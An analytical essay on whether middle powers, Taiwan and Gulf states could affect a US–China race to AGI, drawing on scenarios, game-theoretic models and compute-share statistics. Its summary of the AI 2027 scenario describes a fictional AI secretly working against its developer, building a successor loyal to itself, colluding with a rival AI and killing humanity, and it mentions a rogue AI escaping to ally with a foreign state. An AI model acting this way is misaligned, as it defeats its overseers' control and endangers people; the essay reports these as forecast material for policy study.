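# Middle powers and Gulf compute in scenarios of a US–China race to AGI

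## What the race scenarios say about other countries

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people can. Since 2024, several widely read forecasts have described AGI arriving within a few years, usually as part of a race between the United States and China. The best known are two-player scenarios, in which the American and Chinese governments are the only ones whose decisions change the outcome. The countries left out include the middle powers, which have significant wealth, technology or influence over supply chains but no frontier AI developer (a company whose models are among the most capable of their time). The Netherlands, Japan and the Gulf monarchies are examples.

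The race is largely for compute, the AI chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI models. Forecasters measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Training produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies this file and has enough chips can run the same model without paying to train it. The United States tries to keep advanced chips out of China mainly through export controls, laws that require a government licence to sell or transfer listed technology abroad.

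A lead of a few months matters so much in these forecasts because of takeoff, the period in which AI systems automate AI research and progress speeds up sharply. If AI makes a laboratory's research ten times faster, the laboratory does in two months what would otherwise have taken twenty, and a rival two months behind has to make up all of that work.

### The plot of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known two-player scenario. It runs month by month from mid-2025 and splits into two endings in late 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. China, short of chips, merges its AI companies into a national project under the fictional DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human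 and is covertly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the model. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the successor arranges a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and the AI they design together kills humanity in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4, rebuilds from a model whose reasoning people can read, absorbs most of its American rivals' compute and regains the lead. It then builds a superintelligent AI that obeys it, which bargains with a disloyal Chinese one, and the scenario ends with a world government under American control.

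AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and is explicitly presented as a forecast, not a recommendation. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario mostly extrapolates trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores until the end of 2026. The team considers everything after that considerably less grounded, and nearly all of the material on third countries falls in this later period.

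### Taiwan, Russia and the allies

Taiwan comes up more often than any other third country, always as a possible target of attack. In mid-2026 Chinese Party members discuss a blockade or an invasion to cancel the West's advantage in chips. After the theft of Agent-2, both sides move military assets around the island. In August 2027 Chinese hawks again urge action against it, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. No invasion happens, and the scenario describes no decision by the government in Taipei. That omission is odd, because Taiwan could in principle slow the United States down by withholding chips, or ask for something in return for supplying them. Taiwan may have little room to do either because it relies on American protection, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't make that argument.

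In *AI 2027*, Russia makes one attempt to enter the race. Its spies try to steal the same model weights as China at about the same time, but they fail because they started too late and had not infiltrated the right places. The Chinese theft takes under two hours. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the roughly three-terabyte file from each of 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic. Russian spies do routinely steal algorithmic secrets (research methods rather than finished weights) from American companies, but these are of little use because Russia has no notable AGI project to apply them to.

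America's allies know less about OpenBrain's work than America's enemies do, and they do not try to steal any of it. By May 2027, the President has already seen an early version of Agent-3, while allied governments are "out of the loop". This includes Britain, even though OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, before deploying them. The company counts only release to outside customers as deployment, and at this stage Agent-3 works entirely inside OpenBrain, where it is automating research. The promise therefore does not cover the internal use that sets off the takeoff. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in their notes to the story that the European Union is similarly behind, because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. New security rules also push some of OpenBrain's non-American staff out of the project.

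The allies' position improves a little in August. The White House gives the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) useful information and limited access to some copies of Agent-3. The stated purpose is to build goodwill in case of a geopolitical conflict. The allies use the model through an API, which lets them send requests to it on someone else's servers, so they don't receive the weights and Washington can presumably cut off access at any time. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-4, and the model the allies can use is out of date.

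They learn this from the newspapers in October. European leaders accuse the United States of having created a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. This is the largest collective act by third countries in the story, but AI 2027 describes no consequence of it. Washington tightens its control of OpenBrain that month because officials fear that the AI is misaligned (pursuing goals other than the ones its makers intended), that a private company is becoming too powerful, and that people will lose their jobs. AI 2027 does not list foreign governments' demands among the reasons. When the committee in the slowdown ending votes to slow down, the reasons given are again domestic ones, public pressure and the members' own fears.

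The vote is close, though. A 6–4 majority one way leads to extinction and a 6–4 majority the other way leads to survival, so two members changing their votes would change the ending. As the scenario is written, then, even a little foreign influence could matter. A credible threat from a few important suppliers might be enough, or a private warning from an allied intelligence service that two of the members trusted.

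### Third countries in the two endings

Other countries play almost no part in the race ending. While the American and Chinese militaries fill up with AI-designed weapons, the rest of the world looks on in horror. In 2029 two AI systems negotiate a peace and agree on a replacement AI, Consensus-1, which is officially supposed to want the flourishing of America and China, with "everyone else" added in brackets. Later that year the special economic zones in which robots build more robots outgrow the two countries, and new ones open around the world. Somebody in each host country presumably has to agree to this, which the scenario covers in half a sentence by noting that early investors have become trillionaires, so it is not a hard sell. This consent comes too late to affect whether humans keep control, because according to the scenario December 2027 was probably the last month in which they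 had a plausible chance of doing so.

The slowdown ending includes more about other countries. In December 2027, diplomats consider merging American and Chinese research into one international project or setting up an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they do neither. In February 2028, Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures" but never takes any, and some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, though Europe lacks the capabilities for one. Countries in the Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily as they realize how little they now matter. The story never names a Gulf state, and this mention of the Middle East is its closest reference to the Gulf.

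In July 2028 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty, and the following month chip factories start converting to make chips that run only treaty-compliant AI. If TSMC still makes most of America's AI chips then, the treaty's central mechanism depends on Taiwanese factories, and perhaps on Dutch and Japanese equipment too. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention no talks with any of these countries. They may assume that production has moved to American soil by then, or that a superintelligent negotiator would get any supplier to agree. Either assumption could be right, but each takes for granted an outcome that a government would otherwise have a say in.

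By 2030 an AI-assisted coup has replaced the Chinese Communist Party, and similar events have happened in other countries. States are joining a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. Foreign aid has helped to end poverty in developing countries. The rest of the world does rather well materially in this ending, but it played no part in bringing it about. At one point the American committee discusses whether its AI should weigh the interests of all humans or only those of Americans, and mostly tries to avoid answering.

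### No decision that changes the plot

Other countries appear in *AI 2027*, but none of their decisions changes the plot. The Russian theft attempt, the loophole in the British agreement, the access for the Five Eyes and the October summits could all be removed without changing anything else in the story. Removing TSMC would make the American buildup impossible, but the plot depends on TSMC's factories rather than on any choice by Taiwan.

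Two passages come close to being exceptions. In the first, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, active for years, add to the American backlash against AI after the October leak. Public pressure is one of the two reasons for the vote in the slowdown ending, so on a strict reading Russia makes a small contribution to humanity's survival. The same bots are also active before the race ending, where they make no difference.

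The other is a danger that the characters discuss but never face. In August 2027, American intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary. Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate this with Hernán Cortés, who escaped Tenochtitlan, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, and returned to destroy the capital with an army of mostly local troops. The comparison is striking in a two-player story because it is about middle powers. Cortés could not have won without cities that had their own grievances and chose to back him. In the plot, the only foreign partner an American AI finds is the Chinese AI.

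Inference Magazine's sympathetic but sceptical review of *AI 2027* makes the same complaint in harsher terms. The reviewer writes that the story casts all nations except two as "background extras", calls this the view from inside a Bay Area bubble, and predicts that other countries will not be so irrelevant. The argument is mostly about secrecy. AI companies have to sell their models to pay for research, so the best capabilities should stay fairly public and foreign governments should have a reasonable idea of what exists. A government that knew capabilities were being hidden from it would feel threatened, which gives even the great powers a reason not to hide them. The reviewer also notes how little anyone has written about AGI and the balance of power in places such as the Middle East, South Asia or Eastern Europe.

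The strength of this objection depends on the speed of the takeoff, as the reviewer more or less concedes. The reviewer expects AI coders to raise research output by between 20% and a factor of three. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, algorithmic progress is four times faster by March 2027 and about fifty times faster by September. At the slower pace, a government has years to notice what is happening and respond, but at the faster pace OpenBrain can support itself with revenue from earlier products while keeping its new models private, and commercial pressure to release them comes too late to help anyone abroad.

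Third countries are less helpless in the fast version than the story implies. Allied governments learn the truth in October 2027 and have until December to act. Two months is too short to found a national AI program, and the European leaders who call for one in February 2028 are plainly too late. But two months may be long enough for a government to stop a shipment of machine parts or cut the power to a data center on its territory. Kokotajlo and colleagues have foreign governments protest and, in Europe's case, try to catch up, but none of them uses what it already controls. This is partly because the scenario assumes that by August 2027 American companies have about 70% of the world's compute and 10% is in China, which leaves no third country with a large share.

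### Two earlier arguments about the race

Aschenbrenner (2024) set much of the pattern for this kind of forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024 after he left OpenAI. Kannegieter (2024), in a critical article for Lawfare, summarizes its thesis as the claim that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that the survival of the free world depends on who gets superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner wants an industrial mobilization that would raise American electricity production by tens of percent, protection of AI secrets against Chinese espionage, and eventually a government takeover of the leading laboratories. The contest is between America and China, as in *AI 2027*, but unlike Kokotajlo and colleagues, he argues for a policy rather than telling a story, and he gives other countries a somewhat larger role.

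Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead an alliance of democracies. The allies strengthen the American side but have no course of their own, so they fit the two-player pattern, while his remarks on the Gulf do not. He insists that the United States, not a Middle Eastern dictator, must control the core infrastructure for AGI. This warning makes sense only if a host government could do something with the data centers on its soil, such as seize them or let somebody copy the weights. This is an exception to the finding about *AI 2027*, because here a third country's decision could change who wins. Aschenbrenner's advice amounts to making sure that no Gulf ruler can ever make that decision.

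Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reviews the dated predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, whose decisions are harder to predict. Commercial deals and looser export controls have also departed from the security response that Aschenbrenner expected. One essay is a small sample, but it suggests that forecasters who are good at extrapolating chips and power plants may not be as good at predicting governments. This matters for third countries because their part in the race depends mostly on what their governments decide.

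*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence partly carries over to advanced AI. Two nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. In the AI version, a state that saw a rival closing in on dominance would sabotage the rival's project, through cyberattacks or if necessary by striking its data centers, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage the rival from trying. Kokotajlo and colleagues link to the paper at the point in the slowdown ending where China considers going to war to stop an American lead.

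A state does not need its own frontier AI developer to sabotage another country's. Hendrycks and his co-authors have mainly the great powers in mind, and an American reader will naturally think of China, but Russia also has capable hackers and a nuclear arsenal. If the deterrence argument is sound, Russia could hold back an American project about as well as China could. Such sabotage could be one of the "strategic countermeasures" of February 2028, which Kokotajlo and colleagues mention once and don't develop.

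## When a third country counts as a player

As the argument about sabotage shows, a state can affect the race without competing in it, so lacking a frontier developer isn't enough reason to leave a country out of a scenario. Leaving it out is harmless if nothing it could feasibly do would change when AGI arrives, who develops it first, how careful the developers are, or how the race ends.

A country is a player if it could change at least one of these four things. A player is a veto holder if it can stop or seriously delay others by refusing something they need. It is a swing state if it can't stop anybody but would noticeably strengthen whichever side it joined. A bystander can't change any of the four, although AI may still make it rich or ruin it.

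A move is feasible only if a government could make it in time and bear the retaliation. Taiwan could physically stop shipping chips, but its reliance on American protection may rule that out. The size of the change matters too. In *AI 2027*, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, so a decision that sped up or slowed either side by about that much could change who comes first, though one that shifted it by two weeks probably couldn't.

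The test leaves out some kinds of importance by design. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, accepts that policy in the places where companies develop AI has outsized leverage over everyone else, but adds that countries without frontier systems matter greatly to how AI affects people's lives. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, goes further and describes two separate contests. In the first, the United States and China compete to be first. In the second, all other countries choose between different kinds of dependence on those two, and they can get AI that is good enough without building frontier models. A scenario could leave out the second contest and still be right about who wins the first, provided the other countries have no leverage over the United States or China.

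### Who is a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the competing definitions, which draw on military and material strength, regional influence, behavior in multilateral institutions and how states describe themselves. Writers on AI usually use the term more narrowly. Leicht uses it for advanced economies that have some niche or source of leverage in a world dominated by great AI powers, and his shorthand is the G20 without the United States and China.

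Schwab and colleagues drop wealth as a criterion, partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in their sample. Instead they require that a jurisdiction host no frontier developer and that its market, regional influence or regulation affect how companies deploy models. Their cut-off for a frontier developer follows a Californian law that applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere both train general-purpose models with estimated compute below the cut-off, and either country would leave the list if its company did one much larger training run.

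The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* uses the term "AI bridge powers", which stresses what mid-sized economies could build by pooling their resources. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, uses "technological swing states" for countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India, which have real technical and political capacity but can't impose rules on the whole system. Much of the influence she describes is over standards, audits and the language of summits, and it isn't obvious that this would change any of the four outcomes, except perhaps how much care developers take.

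The G20 shorthand leaves out Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, and includes the Netherlands only through the European Union. A definition for race scenarios has to give weight to supply chains, or it will miss some of the countries most likely to count as players.

### The case for two players

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes the best case for a two-player model in *Why America Wins*. *Why America Wins* responds to readers who thought *AI 2027* underrated China, so it says little about other countries. But its four main premises, if they hold, also justify leaving those countries out of the model.

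The AI Futures Project expects compute to decide the race. It treats AI progress as the product of compute and better algorithms, and argues that no country can keep a large lead in algorithms because ideas leak. It also doesn't expect talent to make up for a shortage of chips. In its takeoff model, AI systems as good as the best human researchers multiply the supply of research talent by 1,000, but progress becomes only 25 times faster because they are waiting for chips to run their experiments. A Chinese advantage in talent of two to four times would make little difference.

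The natural objection is that developers with less compute have not so far been far behind. In mid-2025 Leicht estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were roughly half a year behind the frontier. A year later, Späth found that they were still closing the gap within months. The premise is right if models trained on a small fraction of the leaders' compute fall steadily further behind once the leaders automate their research. Even that would hardly show that third countries are unimportant, because suppliers of compute become more important as compute does.

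**The United States and China hold nearly all the compute.** The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%, and expects similar shares through 2027. The compute in a single project matters more than these totals. American compute is split among companies, so the leading American project would have only 15–20% of the world's total, while China would gather 10% into one national project. This would keep China only a few months behind, even with a fifth of America's chips.

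On paper, the rest of the world has as much compute as the Chinese national project. The Oxford Martin School's argument for combining resources draws on this kind of possibility. Forethought, a research organization, doesn't recommend that middle powers develop their own frontier AI, because catching up with the United States seems very hard, but this leaves open whether they could match China. Total compute isn't enough to tell, because the chips are spread across many countries and some may belong to American companies. A better measure would be how many chips a coalition could legally take over and connect for one training run.

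**Takeoff comes too soon for anyone else to build.** The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period in 2027–2028, while China won't have a full chip supply chain of its own before 2030. It concedes that a takeoff in the 2030s would put China in a strong position. A later takeoff would also help other countries, though less, since they would start from further behind.

Its dates have since moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that fully automates coding was late 2029 until an update in early 2026, when the AI Futures Project brought it forward. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments stepped in. All of these dates are too soon for a country to found a chip industry, but a rich country may still have time to buy chips and train a large model. That depends on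 how long a new entrant would need.

The two-player model holds only if allied suppliers have no choice but to do what Washington wants. There is good evidence that they usually cooperate, but that is a weaker claim. TSMC makes the best chips, using equipment from America and its allies, and the AI Futures Project concludes that this puts it "within the US sphere of influence". That phrase could mean either that the suppliers usually cooperate or that they have no choice.

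South Korea falls somewhere in between. Tran cites projections that it would make over 60% of the world's memory chips by 2025, and more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. When American export controls threatened the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, Seoul had enough bargaining power to obtain waivers that let them keep bringing in American equipment. But the waivers depended on the American executive, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht doubts that advanced economies will simply follow along. He argues that governments that misunderstand AI progress may drift into dependence on America's adversaries or try to hinder the technology. The most informative evidence would be a case in which an ally refused a burdensome American demand, and how Washington responded.

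### A short race makes suppliers harder to replace

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programs by withholding what they supply, but expects the superpowers to build domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". If takeoff comes in 2027–2028, the race would end before those supply chains were ready, so the superpowers would still depend on these three countries during it.

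The best reply is that in a short race the laboratories would mostly use chips they already have. How true this is depends on how fast they add more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an 18-month takeoff in which installed compute doubles every six months, so seven-eighths of the compute in use at the end arrives during the takeoff. Gan doesn't consider a halt in supply, but his equations imply that if compute stayed at its starting level, the takeoff would take about 32 months.

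The fourteen-month figure is an upper bound from a model with illustrative inputs. A real embargo wouldn't stop chips already on their way, and a supplier might give in after a month. But fourteen months is much longer than China's three-to-six-month lag, so a halt that had a third of that effect and hit mainly American companies could plausibly change who reached AGI first.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is nevertheless pessimistic about middle powers. It argues that when AI automates AI research, access to the best AI outweighs every other factor, and the leader's advantage can only grow. Middle powers can neither compete nor force a halt by themselves. Some have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat is hard to use against gradual research, because it is unclear what would trigger it and it can't be carried out on a small scale. Their remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager",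 in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war and then respects its ally's sovereignty.

If progress stalls before AI can automate research, no single factor is likely to dominate, according to the paper, which makes no detailed forecast for this case. The two-player model therefore fits a fast takeoff best, at least when it comes to building AI. The pattern is partly reversed for suppliers, who can matter more in a fast takeoff because it leaves the least time to replace them.

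### Every scenario has to simplify

The two-player model also has a modest defense, which is that no story can follow the decisions of nearly two hundred governments. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* limits its framework to whether China is racing, because China is currently America's main competitor at the frontier, and says the framework would need adjusting if other competitors emerged. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise takes the parties to be "presumably the United States and China".

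Counting only the countries that are racing is reasonable for a question such as which laboratory will be ahead next year, but it excludes suppliers and hosts, however much they could do. *AI 2027* forecasts a race without third countries, but its follow-up plan for a good ending apparently needs them. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the recommended deal would begin with the United States and China but ultimately include every country that controls a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. One option is to put new data centers in third countries, with America building in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without starting a world war if the deal collapsed. Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host them.

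### How much is a refusal worth?

A small calculation can illustrate, though not estimate, how much a country's power depends on which part of the race one looks at. It uses the Shapley value, which is a player's average contribution to a joint result over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the result counts as 1, and in each order the player whose arrival makes success possible gets the full 1.

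Suppose that controlling the outcome takes more than half of the world's compute, and that the United States has about 70%, as in *AI 2027*. The United States then has enough by itself, and everyone else's combined 30% is too little. Whatever order countries join a coalition in, it gains control only when the United States joins. The United States therefore has a Shapley value of 1, and everyone else, including China, has a value of 0. Taken literally, this is a case for a scenario with only one player.

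The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. If America instead had 49%, China had 15%, and all other countries pooled their 36%, any two of the three would together have a majority, but none would have one alone. Each would therefore have a value of 1/3.

Now suppose that advanced chips can't be made without all four of their suppliers. The last supplier to join makes production possible. Each supplier comes last in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so each has a value of 1/4, whatever its size. By this measure, a small country with one essential factory matters as much as a superpower that supplies another essential part.

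The value of 1/4 overstates the small country's power if another supplier can replace it. If a fifth supplier can do the same job as one of the original four, the original makes the difference only when the other three have joined and its substitute hasn't, which happens in 6 of the 120 orders in which the five could join. Its value falls from 1/4 to 1/20, while each of the three without a substitute rises to 3/10. A substitute that takes five years to build doesn't reduce the original supplier's power in a race that ends in two, so a supplier that is powerful in 2027 may have almost no power by 2035.

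Coercion has a similar effect. The calculation assumes that each supplier decides freely and loses nothing by refusing. If the United States is one of the four and can compel two of the others, by threatening their security or cutting off parts they need, only two independent decisions remain. The United States and the last free supplier then have 1/2 each. The compelled suppliers are still indispensable to production, but they count as bystanders in the terms used here because they no longer have a choice.

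### Would a middle power be one more racer?

Extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of why. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

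A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

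When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams rises, unless *μ* is at least *en*, when every team chooses full safety.

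When every team knows every team's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, *Δ*, matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up would have to accept a level of *s* − *Δ* to draw level, and winning would then be worth *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These values are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can choose that safety level, up to full safety, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Extra teams raise the risk because they are likely to narrow the gap between the top two.

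The exception arises when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks that strong ones avoid. Adding another team raises the risk as usual if skill matters little, but lowers it if skill matters a lot, because a weak team is less likely to win. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a third team joining two others, with enmity at 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk when skill matters little (*μ* = 1): two teams → three | Risk when skill matters a lot (*μ* = 4): two teams → three |
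|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
| Only its own | 56% → 63% | 4.7% → 3.1% |
| Everyone's | 42% → 53% | 12% → 17% |

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real *μ* or *e*, but newer work supports the usual result that more teams mean more risk. In Gan's model, adding laboratories also makes each one race harder, and total risk rises in the cases he calibrates. As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

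Most middle powers are unlike an extra team in the model. The model draws every team's capability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to win as any other team, but a country without a frontier developer starts far behind. If everyone knows this, the country's entry changes nothing, because the leader responds only to the runner-up. A coalition strong enough to take first or second place, however, could narrow the leader's margin and make the race more dangerous.

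However, a middle power can change the race between the other two. Suppose everyone's capabilities are known, enmity is 0.5 and the leader's margin is 0.4. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If a third country then supplies the runner-up with enough chips to halve the margin, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. The third country never entered the race and has no payoff in the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hits all the competing firms equally. A real disaster would presumably harm the supplier too.

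## Hosting, owning and controlling compute

A country can make chips available to one side only if they are in some sense its own. Its share of the world's compute can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies or government own, the chips its developers use, or the chips whose supply its government can license or cut off. The United States has a large share in all four senses, so forecasters have had little reason to separate them. A smaller country can have a large share in one sense and none in another.

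A government that hosts compute can cut the electricity, send in inspectors or seize the machines, but hosting alone doesn't let it use them. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of American export rules, that a chip, unlike a missile, is useful to anyone who can connect to it, wherever they are. Ownership doesn't reliably show who uses the chips either. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

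The US government mostly controls the supply of compute. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of compute to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded the caps, but Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that the caps had already shown other governments that the United States was willing and able to control access. Chip shortages increase US leverage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on new data centers.

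A host that cuts the power to chips has an effect the same day. Refusing further licences works more slowly because the installed chips keep running. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, a country that started with 10% of the stock and bought nothing more would still have between 7% and 8% after three months, but only about 3% after a year.

American law has also begun to separate these relations. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, issued a rule on rented compute, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes. Suppliers need a licence to ship chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute, so this requirement depends on who uses the compute. A second requirement is based on location and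 covers any advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but buyers with American headquarters are exempt from it if the exporter reports the shipments every month. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

### An American data center on foreign soil

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data center in Abu Dhabi for an American AI developer, and an Emirati state fund has put up part of the money. OpenAI's Stargate UAE broadly fits this description. The whole site counts as Emirati by location but American by use, and the US government controls the supply of chips. Who owns it depends on whether the fund bought a share of the building, the chips or the company. Anyone compiling a table with one row per country still has to decide where to count the site.

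While relations are good, the American developer decides what runs at the UAE site. The UAE collects rent and a return on its investment, but it gets no compute unless the contract reserves some for Emirati users. In a serious quarrel, the UAE could stop the work by cutting the power, which gives it a potential veto over whatever runs at the site. Hosting does not make it a competitor, though, because continuing the work without the developer would be much harder. It would need the model weights, engineers who could run the cluster and, before long, more chips.

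The state fund's stake gives the UAE little extra control over the compute. The UAE could cut the power whether or not it had invested, and having invested gives it a reason not to. The stake would matter more if the fund owned the chips outright and leased them to the American developer. The fund could then let the lease run out and look for another tenant, subject to the American export licence's conditions.

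Location also determines which other states can interfere with compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. The site is within Iran's range regardless of American ownership, use and licensing.

### What the published shares count

Forecasters often switch between hosting, owning and controlling compute within an argument. The AI Futures Project supports its estimate of national compute shares in 2024 with a survey of the locations of more than 500 AI supercomputers. It then credits Google with about 15% of the world's compute, which Google owns, and OpenAI with 5–10%, which OpenAI mostly rents. The August 2027 chapter of *AI 2027* likewise counts American compute by owner and Chinese compute by location, which leaves 20% unattributed.

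Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has the newest figures by location, estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. The estimate uses customs records, which can show where advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them are first packaged in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

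The American share of new compute is also rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's figures, puts it at 60–63% a year for 2022–2024 and about 72% for 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 78%. If the newsletter copied the earlier years correctly, the AI Futures Project's 75% for 2024 is too high as a count of all chips by location. Surveys of supercomputers probably miss many smaller installations outside the United States. They also miss a good deal of compute in China, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds.

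Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rented abroad.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. The median is about 3% of a world total of roughly 20 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely and puts China's total at about 2.8 million. That is 14% of the same world total, or somewhat less of the total in April. China's share therefore ranges from 5% to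 about 14%, depending on whether the count includes smuggled chips and remote use.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supplies the numbers for a scenario about Europe's place in the race, extends furthest into the future. Its forecast for Europe adds up existing and announced data centers of at least 10 megawatts. The figure for other countries relies on large announced projects, the Chinese figure follows forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, and the US figure is the remainder. Europe's share is therefore based on where data centers are located, while China's starts from Epoch's data on who owns the compute.

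| Source | Period | What it counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Advanced AI chips, mainly by location | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| *AI 2027* | August 2027 (scenario) | Compute of American companies; compute in China | 70% | 10% | 20%, unassigned |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Compute by owner | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% | about 24%, including other American companies |
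| Epoch AI | 2022 to mid-2026 | Compute by location | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Europe 2031 | 2031 (forecast) | Gigawatts, mainly by location | just under 70% | 15% | 16% (Europe 5%, others 11%) |

### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

A country's share of compute can depend as much on the unit of measurement as on whether we count what it hosts, owns or controls. Europe 2031 puts China's present share at about 11% in gigawatts, the electrical power of its AI data centers, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents for the same chips. Chinese hardware does less computing per watt, and the two figures together imply that a gigawatt in China provides about 40% as much compute as a gigawatt elsewhere. Counting chips also overstates China's share of compute. On Epoch's location data, it received 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute.

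The forecast for 2031 is in gigawatts because it focuses mostly on energy policy and on Europe's position relative to America, which uses the same chips. Gigawatts are misleading for a comparison with China. If Chinese hardware were still as inefficient in 2031, China would have 15% of the gigawatts but less than 7% of the computing, measured in H100-equivalents. Third countries would have 16% of the gigawatts and nearly 18% of the computing, provided that they bought the same chips as the Americans. They would therefore have more than two and a half times as much computing as China, although the published forecast puts the two about level.

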